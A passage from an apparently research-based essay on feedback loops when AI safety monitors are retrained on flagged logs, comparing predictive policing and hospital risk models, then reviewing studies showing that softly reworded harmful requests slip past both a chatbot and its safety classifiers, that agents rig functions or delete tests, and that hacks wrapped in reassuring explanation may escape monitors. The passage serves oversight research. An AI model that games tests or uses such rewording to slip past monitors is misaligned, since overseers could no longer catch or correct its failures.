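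Semsar and colleagues used crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of policing under PredPol and under hot-spot policing, an older practice that sends officers to places with many recent crimes. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime, and in half of the settings residents also reported 40% of crimes. Both approaches developed feedback loops, so abandoning the software for simpler methods would not have removed the problem. PredPol detected more crime on average in most settings and usually spread patrols more fairly. In some settings the patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. This is consistent with the urn model, in which a starting advantage can grow whatever its source.

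A randomised trial in Los Angeles gives more reassuring results. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map of 20 target boxes, randomly assigned to come from either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference between the two in the racial and ethnic make-up of arrests. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes, but those boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, not arrests. Brantingham and colleagues accept that a system built on arrests or discretionary offences might behave worse.

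The trial was a fair test of whether the algorithm's map changed who officers arrested that day, but a poor test of slow feedback. Algorithm days and analyst days took place in the same divisions, so a crime recorded on an algorithm day became part of the history available for every later map, including the analysts'. A feedback loop that built up over months could have affected both groups equally. Semsar and colleagues also point out that the trial did not examine how patrols concentrate over long use. Chapman and colleagues add that people affiliated with PredPol ran such trials, which covered a narrow set of crimes.

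The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million predictions from PredPol's wider use and found persistent differences in race and income between targeted and untargeted neighbourhoods. These differences could come from feedback, uneven reporting or uneven crime, so they do not show that feedback was the cause.

Jabri comes closer to measuring the feedback. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used in its forecasts, which changed the boxes officers received. PredPol kept computing the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without directed patrols. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes, which Jabri puts at nearly 30%, and the crime did not appear to move to nearby areas. Recorded traffic incidents seemed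 to rise, though the result was only marginally significant.

Lum and Isaac's assumption that patrols raise recorded crime therefore has some support for traffic offences, but patrols lower recorded burglary and robbery. Patrols that deter burglary reduce the number of reports from the box, so its forecast falls. The traffic offences that patrols uncover add to the record, and would raise the forecast if the system counted them. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the types of crime in the data.

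### Flags compared with patrols

Flagged transcripts in a deployment log correspond to discovered incidents, because the monitor's existing scores determine where they come from. Outside reports correspond to calls from residents. The urn model gives some reason for optimism, since even a 1% weight on reports kept some attention on a neglected area. But the formula assumes that residents report crime in proportion to its true rate. An engineer who never notices a rigged function won't report it, and if the monitor doesn't flag it either, that failure adds no balls to the urn.

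The repair also works poorly for a monitor with a fixed threshold, because transcripts below the threshold have no chance of review. In the worked example, each of the 20 flagged rigged functions was certain to be reviewed, so each gets a weight of 1, and the reweighted count stays at 20 when the true count is 1,000. Counting each one as 50 would give the right total, but the 20 may not resemble the other 980.

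To recover those 980, the developer has to give them a real chance of review. If reviewers read a random 1% of unflagged transcripts, or about 10,000, they should find about ten of the missed rigged functions, and each would count as 100. Reading that many transcripts is a burden similar in kind to that of random tax audits.

The loop also differs from the urn model in that fine-tuning makes the failures the monitor catches rarer, whereas patrols in the urn model never change the crime rate. In this respect, the loop looks more like the burglary patrols in Jabri's data.

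A police force, however, has a fixed number of officers to send out. When a burglary box falls out of the top 24, another takes its place, and officers see streets they had not been directed to before. A monitor with a fixed threshold doesn't replace the transcripts it stops flagging. After fine-tuning eliminates most cases of test deletion, the monitor flags fewer transcripts, and a rigged function that scores 0.35 still falls below the 0.8 threshold.

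The developer could imitate the police by reviewing a fixed number of transcripts each round instead of every transcript above a threshold. If reviewers always read the 1,000 highest-scoring transcripts, lower-scoring cases would take the places that deleted tests used to fill, and some of them might be rigged functions. How soon reviewers found those would depend on how many harmless transcripts also score above 0.35. In a log of a million transcripts, there could easily be too many harmless ones for reviewers to reach the rigged functions.

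## Hospital risk models retrained on records they have influenced

Hospitals use risk models to predict which patients will die or deteriorate, so that staff can act early. Doctors treat patients differently after seeing a prediction, which can change the outcome the hospital records. Developers may then train the next model on that record. Like the policing comparison, this one applies mainly to the monitor's half of the shared-log loop. The policing software lacked records from places officers didn't visit, whereas a hospital model can have a full set of records in which some labels are wrong.

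### How a wrong prediction becomes the label

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, describe a cycle in which a model's errors corrupt later labels and retraining on those labels reinforces the errors. Eventually the model predicts its own outputs instead of what its developers built it to predict. In their example, a model wrongly classifies an intensive-care patient as terminally ill. Clinicians move the patient to palliative care, which eases suffering without trying to cure, and the patient dies sooner than necessary. The death then makes the model's prediction look correct in the hospital's records.

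Write *y* = 1 if the patient would die even with full treatment and *y* = 0 if not. Let *g*(*x*) = 1 if the model predicts death for a patient with features *x*, and let *z* = 1, with probability *p*, if a wrong prediction takes effect. The recorded label *ŷ* is then

- 1 if *y* = 1
- 1 if *y* = 0, *g*(*x*) = 1 and *z* = 1
- 0 otherwise

The hospital records a death if the patient would have died anyway, or if the model wrongly predicted death and the prediction caused the death. The probability *p* is below 1 if clinicians sometimes ignore the model or if some patients survive its mistakes. Adam and colleagues mostly studied the worst case, *p* = 1, in which every false positive becomes a recorded death.

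In that case, the records show a death for every patient the model expected to die. A new model that fitted these records perfectly would give all of these patients a 100% risk. Real models also generalise to similar patients, so people who were just below the threshold may move above it after the next update. In an earlier paper, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), Adam, Chang and colleagues found that if clinicians fully trust the model, its false-positive rate "grows uncontrollably" with the number of updates.

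### Why the recorded scores can look stable

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 intensive-care patients would die despite treatment. A model correctly predicts 70 of those deaths but also predicts death for 171 of the 900 patients who would survive, a false-positive rate of 19%. If all 171 errors take effect, the hospital records 271 deaths. The model's scores then depend heavily on which outcomes one uses:

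| | Outcomes with full treatment | Outcomes in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted deaths that are correct (precision) | 70 of 241 (29%) | 241 of 241 (100%) |
| Deaths that the model predicted (recall) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 241 of 271 (89%) |
| Survivors wrongly predicted to die | 171 of 900 (19%) | 0 of 729 (0%) |

These numbers are invented, but the zero in the last row follows from the label rule when *p* = 1. Adam and colleagues warn that a model can deteriorate while its performance on recorded labels seems stable or even improves. Researchers can detect this decline in a simulation because they still have the original outcomes, whereas a hospital has only the records.

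The hospital would probably notice deaths rising from 100 to 271, but the rise could have other causes, such as sicker patients. Adam and colleagues point out that a change in the overall death rate may be a reason to take the model offline, but it doesn't identify which records are wrong.

Testing before launch can't reveal error amplification either. Hospitals often run a *silent trial*, in which the model scores current patients but clinicians don't see the predictions. This can measure the model's initial accuracy, but hidden predictions can't affect anyone's care. Once the model is in use, its influence on the data can be a major source of bias in evaluating it, according to Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*. Similarly, a developer who tests a monitor before its flags decide any labels learns how good that monitor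 is, but not what will happen to its successors.

### Two decades of simulated updates

Adam and colleagues measured the decline using MIMIC-IV, a dataset from an intensive-care unit in Boston. They drew about 31,000 samples from it, and the models used 48 clinical and demographic features to predict death within 48 hours. They trained each model on data from 1996 to 1998, then updated it every year and tested it on the following year's patients. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who dies than to a random patient who survives. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They plotted the declines but did not tabulate them, so the comparisons below are mostly about which models declined more.

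The threshold for predicting death clearly affected the results. A common practice is to choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and on these data that gave a false-positive rate of 0.19. Adam and colleagues proposed simulating several updates and choosing the threshold that performs best on average, considering only thresholds that doctors would find useful. If there is too little data for this, they recommend choosing the useful threshold with the fewest false positives. This simpler rule gave a false-positive rate of 0.09, and the resulting models did better on average after 2002. In the largest network, it also led to a higher final F1 score than choosing the best F1 threshold at every update.

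More flexible models declined faster when many labels were wrong. At an initial false-positive rate of 0.2, logistic regression, the simplest model, lost much less accuracy than the deeper neural networks. At 0.1, model size had no clear effect. Without error amplification, the largest network overtook logistic regression once it had enough data, so a developer who compared the two under those conditions could choose the one that would later decline more. Standard methods for limiting overfitting slowed the decline substantially.

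Frequent updates did more harm than rare ones when each update used only a window of recent records, but not when each used all the data so far. Suppose a developer has 10,000 clean records from before launch and 20,000 later ones, of which 10% have wrong labels. If the developer trains on only the latest 10,000 records, 10% of the labels are wrong. Training on all 30,000 lowers this to 6.7%, because the clean records dilute the errors.

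### Which remedies worked

Adam and colleagues got the best results on the hospital data with the crudest remedy, which was to discard every new record for which the model had predicted death. This removed all the wrong labels, and the next model could still learn from deaths that the previous one had failed to predict.

Two other methods helped less. One gave more weight to training records that improved performance on a small, clean validation set. But when errors were not being amplified, it did worse than no correction, because it slowed learning from new data. The other adjusted the training for the model's known false-positive rate. Adam and colleagues recommend it because it takes little compute and is easy to add, although it worked less well on a second dataset, on income.

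Attempts to find the individual wrong labels mostly failed. On the income data, labels corrupted by the model were harder to find than labels flipped at random. On a third dataset, about credit risk, no method found the corrupted labels more reliably than chance. This makes sense because the wrong labels belong to cases that already looked positive to the model, so they don't stand out.

One comparison suggests that correcting errors at random works better than reducing them by moving the threshold. Adam and colleagues compared a model with a false-positive rate of 0.2, half of whose errors, chosen at random, were corrected before they reached the records, with a model that had a rate of 0.1 and no corrections. Both began with roughly the same number of wrong labels, but the first model's performance declined considerably less, because its corrections covered all kinds of false positives,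 while the stricter threshold removed only borderline ones. This suggests that a developer who can review only a limited number of transcripts would do better to review a random sample than the cases just below the threshold.

### A monitor's misses entered as clean

The experiments covered false positives, but Adam and colleagues say the same results hold symmetrically if false negatives change the labels instead. That happens to a monitor when its developer trains it on unflagged transcripts as clean examples. The researchers treated *p* = 1 as a worst case because a clinician can disagree with the model, but it is the normal case for unflagged transcripts because nobody reads them.

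The monitor's recall on these labels is always 100%, because only flagged transcripts can count as failures. These labels also distort any comparison between possible replacements. In the worked example, the first log contains 2,000 real failures, of which the monitor flags 920. Suppose the developer uses that log to compare two new monitors, one that flags the same 920 failures and one that flags all 2,000. The first gets a perfect score. The second appears to raise 1,080 false alarms, which gives it a precision of 46%, so the developer would choose the worse monitor. The developer could prevent this mistake by reading the second monitor's extra flags before scoring it.

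Adam and colleagues also conclude that a low enough error rate can keep the share of corrupted data too small to matter. This is less reassuring for rare failures. In the worked example, only about 0.1% of the million labels are wrong, but 98% of the rigged functions are mislabeled.

The most effective hospital remedy also doesn't transfer well. For a monitor, the corresponding step is to discard every unflagged transcript, which removes the wrong labels along with nearly all of the log. A hospital records every death, including those the model failed to predict, but a monitor's developer has no such record of missed failures. The remaining transcripts are confirmed failures and false alarms. Only the false alarms contradict the old monitor, and training on them makes the new one flag less.

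The developer has one advantage over the hospital, because a reviewer can correct a transcript's label for as long as the company keeps the transcript, while nobody can find out whether a patient who died in palliative care would have survived with treatment. Adam and colleagues warn that seeing a prediction may bias clinicians, and suggest recording their opinions before and after they see it for a random fraction of patients. Likewise, people who review unflagged transcripts should probably judge them without seeing the monitor's score.

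### Patients whom nobody tested

Discarding unflagged transcripts still leaves the developer with selective labels. A closely related problem in medicine, *verification bias*, distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when doctors verify its results only in patients they select. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trace this problem to Begg and Greenes (1983) and show that it can do more than weaken a model's predictions.

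Schubert and colleagues trained three AI models on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models learned to predict which patients would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. Among patients who had been catheterised, the models had an AUC of 0.740 to 0.770. They then applied the models to patients who had undergone neither catheterisation nor a stress test, and checked who died or had another major cardiac event within 30 days. The AUC was between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than guessing, and patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

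Schubert and colleagues attribute this reversal to information that doctors had and the models did not. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets an invasive test only if something else is alarming, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore be associated with serious disease. A model given only the ECG may learn to treat a normal-looking one as a warning sign, which is wrong for the many untested patients whose ECG is normal because they are well.

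Models trained on types of heart attack that are more visible on an ECG kept an AUC of 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients. The AUC of a model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without any ECG changes, fell to 0.310. The 30-day events are an imperfect stand-in for missed disease, but the difference between these results supports the explanation. In simulations, reweighting patients prevented the reversal only when the weights used both the ECG and the information that had influenced the doctors.

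A monitor's flags depend only on the transcript, so they are less likely to cause such a reversal. But it could happen if a developer adds outside reports to the training data. Users may complain about something the transcript doesn't show, such as a program that breaks a month later. If innocent-looking transcripts get a label only after a justified complaint, all the labelled ones will be failures. A monitor trained on them could start to treat an innocent appearance as suspicious.

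### Correct predictions that prevent the outcome

A correct prediction can also mislead the next model. If a model correctly warns that a patient is in danger and doctors save the patient, the record shows a high-risk patient who survived. The label is accurate, but it describes what happens to such patients after a warning, and the next model may treat it as their risk without a warning. Adam and colleagues do not count this problem as error amplification and note that it needs different remedies.

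*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem in general terms. The first model, trained before any warnings, estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome for patients with features *X*. A model trained later estimates E[*Y* | *X*, do(ρ₀)], the average outcome when clinicians have seen the first model's score, ρ₀. If a hospital replaces the first model with the second, it removes the warnings that those outcomes depended on.

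Suppose a group of patients has a 60% risk of death without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%. The first model predicts 60%, so doctors treat the group and 10% die. The model retrained on those records predicts 10%, so doctors stop treating and 60% die. The next model predicts 60% again, and the cycle repeats. Liley and colleagues prove that scores can alternate between two values like this even if every model fits its data perfectly. If doctors respond more gradually, the scores can settle at values that correctly predict patients' risk after doctors have acted on them. But these values don't generally lead to the fewest bad outcomes for the available resources.

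One remedy is to leave a random set of patients unscored and train the next model on them. This removes the bias, but those patients lose any benefit from the warnings, which raises an ethical problem.

Vaid and colleagues estimated how large the effect could be by simulating three uses of risk models with data from 130,000 critical-care admissions. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports that the admissions came from hospitals in New York and Boston. In the first scenario, doctors acted on warnings from a model that predicted death, and the researchers then retrained the model. After one retraining, it lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of surviving patients it does not flag. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) adds that this comparison held sensitivity,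 or recall, at 90%, so the retrained model raised more false alarms while catching the same share of deaths.

The other two scenarios involved a second model, which predicted kidney injury. A model that predicted death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if developers created it after the kidney model was in use. When both ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record which patients a prediction has affected, because most of the proposed corrections need this information.

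This second kind of bias threatens a monitor less if it reads transcripts after the agent has finished, since a flag can't change what the agent has already done. It matters more if the monitor blocks actions as they happen, because the log may then show a dangerous request followed by no harm. The bias could also mislead the developer about the policy. Liley and colleagues give the example of flu vaccination, which can make flu look so rare that vaccination seems unnecessary. Similarly, a developer who sees few deleted tests might remove the examples that taught the policy to stop deleting them.

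### Evidence from a warning system in use

The effect was much smaller in a study of CHARTwatch, an AI system that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since October 2020 to predict when patients on medical wards will deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed patient charts to follow up on 100 consecutive alerts, to help decide whether to retrain the system. They then simulated retraining under different assumptions about how often an alert saves a patient.

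A rate of 10% best matched their observations. They estimated that the bias would change CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but that these changes would add up. Removing patients who had received an alert and then not deteriorated seemed to help, since the alert might have prevented deterioration.

These results support the direction of the effect that Vaid and colleagues simulated, but suggest that it is modest for this system. The effect sizes are not directly comparable because one study measured AUC and the other measured specificity at fixed recall. The retraining in this study was also simulated, though real alerts informed the assumptions.

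The study casts doubt on the assumption that clinicians trust the model's predictions completely. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the 100 alerts, and whether they agreed was associated with what they did next. In a hospital like this, many wrong predictions would probably never become wrong labels, so errors should amplify more slowly than in the worst case. The study does not test error amplification itself, because it concerns deterioration that alerts prevented, not deaths that wrong predictions caused.

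## Safety classifiers that miss what the model answers

The worked example assumed that a monitor would miss almost every rigged function. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured a comparable blind spot in real safety classifiers, which flag harmful requests to a chatbot. A flag matters little if the chatbot would have refused anyway, so Karne checked how often the classifiers flagged the harmful requests that a model answered. There was no feedback between the model and the classifiers, so the results show that both can miss the same harmful requests before any feedback loop begins.

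### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and used an AI model to write each one in three ways. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it, and the blunt version spells out the harm. Two people checked 100 of these sets. One judged that the underlying request stayed the same in 97% of them, and the other in 100%. They were less consistent in telling direct from blunt wording, so the comparison between indirect wording and the other two is more reliable.

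The policy was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. Karne sent it each version eight times and counted a request as answered if at least one response gave usable help. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. In case the softer requests were simply milder, two automatic graders compared the answers with the original request, and for 86% of the 344, both rated at least one answer harmful.

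Four of the monitors were text classifiers that read only the request: Llama Guard 3 from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI and gpt-oss-safeguard from OpenAI. The other three read Gemma's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute as it processes a request. Karne set every monitor to a false-positive rate of 1% on 10,000 harmless messages from real chats. The first two columns below cover the indirect requests, and the last covers the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were softened.

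| Monitor | Share flagged of the 307 that Gemma refused | Share flagged of the 340 that Gemma answered | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Three activation monitors | 66–71% | 21–24% | 259–270 |

Every monitor flagged refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4 for the text classifiers. A developer would not have noticed this from the usual summary scores. WildGuard had an AUC of 0.96 on the indirect requests, yet it missed more than half of those that Gemma answered. Loosening the threshold helped, but at a false-positive rate of 10%, or 100,000 false alarms per million harmless transcripts, the text classifiers still missed more than a third of the 344 on average.

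The gap could also arise because Gemma mostly answers requests about milder topics and the classifiers mostly flag severe ones. To check this, Karne split the results into eight categories of harm. Together, the four text classifiers flagged refused requests more often than answered ones in every category, but only by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88, and a few individual results went the other way. The size of the gap also depends on which policy and classifier are paired. With a second policy, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests, the factors for the text classifiers fell to between 1.0 and 3.4. The monitor gpt-oss-safeguard had almost no gap but still missed 45% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

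### Bluntness read as harm

Karne traced the shared misses to a shortcut in both the policy and the monitors, which treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this inside Gemma, Karne took the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A request's position along the direction of that difference roughly measures how strongly Gemma represents the request as harmful. Positions are measured in standard deviations among harmless messages.

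The average reading was 3.1 for indirect requests that Gemma refused and 1.2 for those it answered. When softer wording turned a refusal into an answer, the reading dropped by an average of 3.8, although the aim of the request was the same. One of the activation monitors applies a threshold of 2.1 to this same reading, so it tends to miss requests that Gemma doesn't recognize as harmful.

Qwen3Guard is a separate model from a different company, but softening the same 344 requests lowered its internal reading too, by 2.1. Karne then left the text unchanged and added the average shift from indirect to blunt wording directly to the classifier's activations. This raised the share of answered indirect requests that it flagged from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect, but a shift computed only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so bluntness alone was enough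 to change the classifier's verdict. Karne ran this test on one classifier and considers the result consistent with the explanation, not proof of it.

A model and its monitor can miss the same harmful requests without sharing a base model. It may be enough that both learned the same shortcut, which could easily happen if most harmful examples in their training data are bluntly worded.

### Training on every wording under both labels

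Karne next tried to remove the shortcut by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests, then tested it on the other 197. Karne reset each version's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chats. The recall column below covers held-out indirect requests that Gemma answers.

| Training data | Recall | Harmless indirect requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.6% |
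| Harmful requests in their original wording | 0.42 | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 0.98 | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 0.89 | 1.1% |

The classifier learned to treat indirect wording as harmful because only the harmful training examples used it. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of the resulting false alarms and kept most of the recall. Average recall on 24 unfamiliar test sets was 0.55, compared with 0.64 without the harmless requests and 0.44 for the original classifier. The fine-tuned classifier also flagged 9.4% of harmless requests that contain an alarming word, up from 0.4% before fine-tuning. More training data and a penalty for changing its scores on harmless text reduced this to 4.8%, but recall on persuasively worded requests fell.

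The repair worked because somebody had already identified the blind spot and written data to cover it. The original classifier's flags could not have supplied that data, since it missed most of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. A developer who knows about the problem could still rewrite flagged blunt requests in softer words and keep the harmful label, because the aim stays the same. This makes a selective log useful, but only for a blind spot that the developer can describe.

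### What a flag-selected log would hold

The published rates allow an estimate of what a shared-log loop would collect, though Karne did not run one. Suppose the log contains every request once in each wording, for a total of 1,941 harmful requests. Gemma refuses 1,518 of them and answers 423. Only the 423 are failures of the policy, because the model behaves well when it refuses a request, even if the user is misbehaving.

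| Monitor choosing the log | Flagged, but Gemma had refused | Flagged, and Gemma had answered | Answered, but not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1,161 | 44 | 379 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1,322 | 146 | 277 |
| WildGuard | 1,341 | 221 | 202 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 1,132 | 220 | 203 |

These counts are approximate because they come from rounded rates. With Llama Guard 3 as the monitor, fewer than 4% of the flagged transcripts show Gemma failing, although it fails on 22% of the requests. Fine-tuning Gemma on all the flagged transcripts would mostly train it to refuse what it already refuses. The 44 transcripts that do show failures are also a skewed sample, because indirect wording accounts for 80% of the real failures but only about 14 of the 44.

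The effect on the monitor depends on how the developer treats the unflagged transcripts. The second row of the training table is a rough guide to the effect of leaving them out, because nearly all of the original requests had direct or blunt wording. Training on those requests raised recall on answered indirect requests from 0.24 to 0.42, so training only on flagged transcripts would probably help the monitor catch some of the requests it misses. It would probably help less than training on Karne's data did, since Karne included requests whether or not the classifier would have flagged them.

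If the developer counts unflagged transcripts as clean, about 550 of the 647 indirect requests enter Llama Guard 3's next training set labeled as harmless. Another of Karne's trials suggests that this could lower recall. When 1,350 harmless requests that were indirect and close to harmful topics were added to the training set of original wordings, Qwen3Guard's recall fell from 0.42 to 0.04, well below its level before any fine-tuning. The labels in that trial were correct, whereas the labels on these 550 requests would be wrong. A real log would also hold far more ordinary traffic, so the trial is better evidence that recall could fall than of how far it would fall. Later rounds of training could then entrench the misses, as in the worked example.

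### From known failures to new kinds

Karne's 24 unfamiliar test sets contain harmful requests in other forms, such as translations, ciphers and appeals to authority. A classifier that does better on them has learned to recognise the same kind of failure in a new form. AutoMonitor-Bench, on which Yang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned monitors, covers different kinds of misbehaviour: explicit safety violations, answers swayed by a user's cues, and specification gaming. It contains 1,505 pairs of cases, each with a bad and a good response to the same task.

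The monitor fine-tuned on all the data became worse at catching specification gaming, and so did one with twice as many parameters. Both monitors were small, so this is weak evidence about what a frontier model would learn from the same examples. The result is consistent with Karne's if learning carries over more easily between forms of the same kind of failure than between different kinds.

Yang and colleagues also compared 22 models as monitors without fine-tuning them. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. Asking monitors to quote evidence for a verdict reduced their misses on explicit safety violations but caused many more false alarms. Asking for quotes hardly helped with answers swayed by cues, perhaps because no single passage in such an answer reveals the problem. A reviewer who wants a quotable reason for every flag might therefore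 get a log that under-represents such failures.

### When models make the same mistakes

Other studies have looked for shared errors across many more models, mostly with multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies.

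When one model grades another, it will mark a shared error as correct because it believes the same wrong answer. For this reason, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, as Kim and colleagues found. A monitor that had to check the policy's factual claims would miss errors it shared with the policy in the same way.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Their measure of similarity is

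(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The similarity measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give each option. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in the same family as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate.

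Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and the stronger model gained more when the two had made different mistakes before training. This suggests that a policy has less to learn from a monitor that errs in the same places. Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. The study shows a correlation but doesn't establish its cause, and its models chose among fixed options, which is quite different from a monitor reading a transcript.

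Shared errors also limit how much voting helps. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so disagreement between models can still point to cases worth checking, as long as a person decides which answer is right.

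### What a second monitor adds

Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, flagging a request if either monitor did. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best pair reduced the misses among the 344 requests from 153 to 108. But this raised the false-positive rate to 1.8%, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When Karne held each pair to a 1% false-positive rate overall, none did better than the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' rankings instead helped only one pair, which missed 133.

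In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than independent monitors would have. The largest excess was only 23 requests out of 344, so the pairs did poorly mostly because each monitor is weak on these requests. But the comparison probably understates how much the monitors have in common, because it covers only requests whose softer wording had already got past Gemma.

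Across all three wordings, Llama Guard 3 misses 38% of the harmful requests and Qwen3Guard misses 24%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 9% of requests. But on indirect requests, they miss 85% and 60%. Even if their misses were independent within each wording, both would miss the same 18% or so of all requests, twice the first estimate.

A second monitor helps more if it works differently from the first. Chenglin Yang tested this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), using AI judges and 174 fixed text-matching rules on 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and a judge, close to the 1.4% expected if those misses were independent.

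To compare such pairs, Chenglin Yang calculates how many independent layers would produce the observed result:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two judges together amount to about 1.3 layers, and the rules with a judge to about 2.1. It is unclear from the data how much of the judges' overlap came from a shared weakness and how much from actions that were hard to judge. The rules also missed 53% of the actions in a domain they had not been written for, and no attacker was trying to evade them.

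Fixed rules would probably catch few of Karne's indirect requests, which don't contain the words a rule would match. Fixed rules suit agent actions better because a command usually has to name the operation it performs.

Chenglin Yang's results also give a reason not to judge a retrained monitor by its own recall. An extra pack of rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that the sets of three judges had missed. A monitor retrained on shared logs could improve in the same way, because it learns from failures that the old monitor already flagged.

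### From requests to agent transcripts

Karne's requests were single messages in English, and the harm was in what the user wanted. When an engineer asks a coding agent to make tests pass, the request is harmless, and any failure is in what the agent does next. The 344 missed requests and the recall of 0.89 after retraining therefore don't measure how often a monitor misses failures by agents.

The text classifiers were also not given Gemma's answers. A monitor that reads stored transcripts would have them, which should make many of these failures easier to catch. Karne used an AI judge that read the answers to decide which requests Gemma had answered. But that judge had an advantage because its instructions already described the request as harmful, and a monitor would have to determine that itself.

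Input length may also change how the monitors rank. *LongGuard* (2026) compared 15 safety classifiers on long inputs and found that WildGuard was among those whose performance collapsed, while gpt-oss-safeguard held up well. Results on short requests are therefore a poor guide to which monitor should read an agent's whole session.

Agents can also review their own work, which tests made of single requests cannot measure. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions for risk or correctness. The models tended to rate the same action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve a code change that followed a prompt injection. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just produced and much weaker for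 prepared examples, so a test built from prepared examples can make self-review look safer than it is. A separate monitor that reads the log in a fresh context should avoid most of this bias.

It is still unclear whether mild wording also hides failures in agent transcripts. An agent that rigs a function could, in its closing message, call the change a fix to match the expected output. This is plausible because Wong and colleagues found that policies can learn to surround a hack with reassuring explanation. A direct test would keep the agent's actions fixed, vary only how bluntly it describes them, and measure how often the monitor flags the transcript.

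## OpenAI's replayed conversations: random traffic against prompts that failed before

Before releasing a new model, a developer can test it by having it answer old conversations from the deployment logs and counting the bad replies. The count depends heavily on which conversations the developer picks. OpenAI has compared random samples of ordinary traffic with prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The comparison is about measurement and doesn't test what happens when a developer retrains a monitor or a policy on the results.

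### Prompts that earlier models failed

OpenAI's first kind of test, *Challenging Prompts*, uses prompts from real traffic that previously led a model to misbehave. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), one of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, explains that the company introduced this set because its older tests had become too easy to show progress. AI graders check whether each reply breaks OpenAI's rules.

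The set of challenging prompts resembles a log of flagged transcripts, because a prompt can enter it only after OpenAI has recognised a failure. It concentrates testing on hard cases, which is useful for rare, severe harms, but it isn't meant to show how often failures happen in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 broke the harassment rules on 21% of the challenging prompts for that category, but in about 0.06% of its real replies. A set built from old failures may also miss failures that only the new model has.

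### Five steps from an old conversation to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the random method, which they call *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

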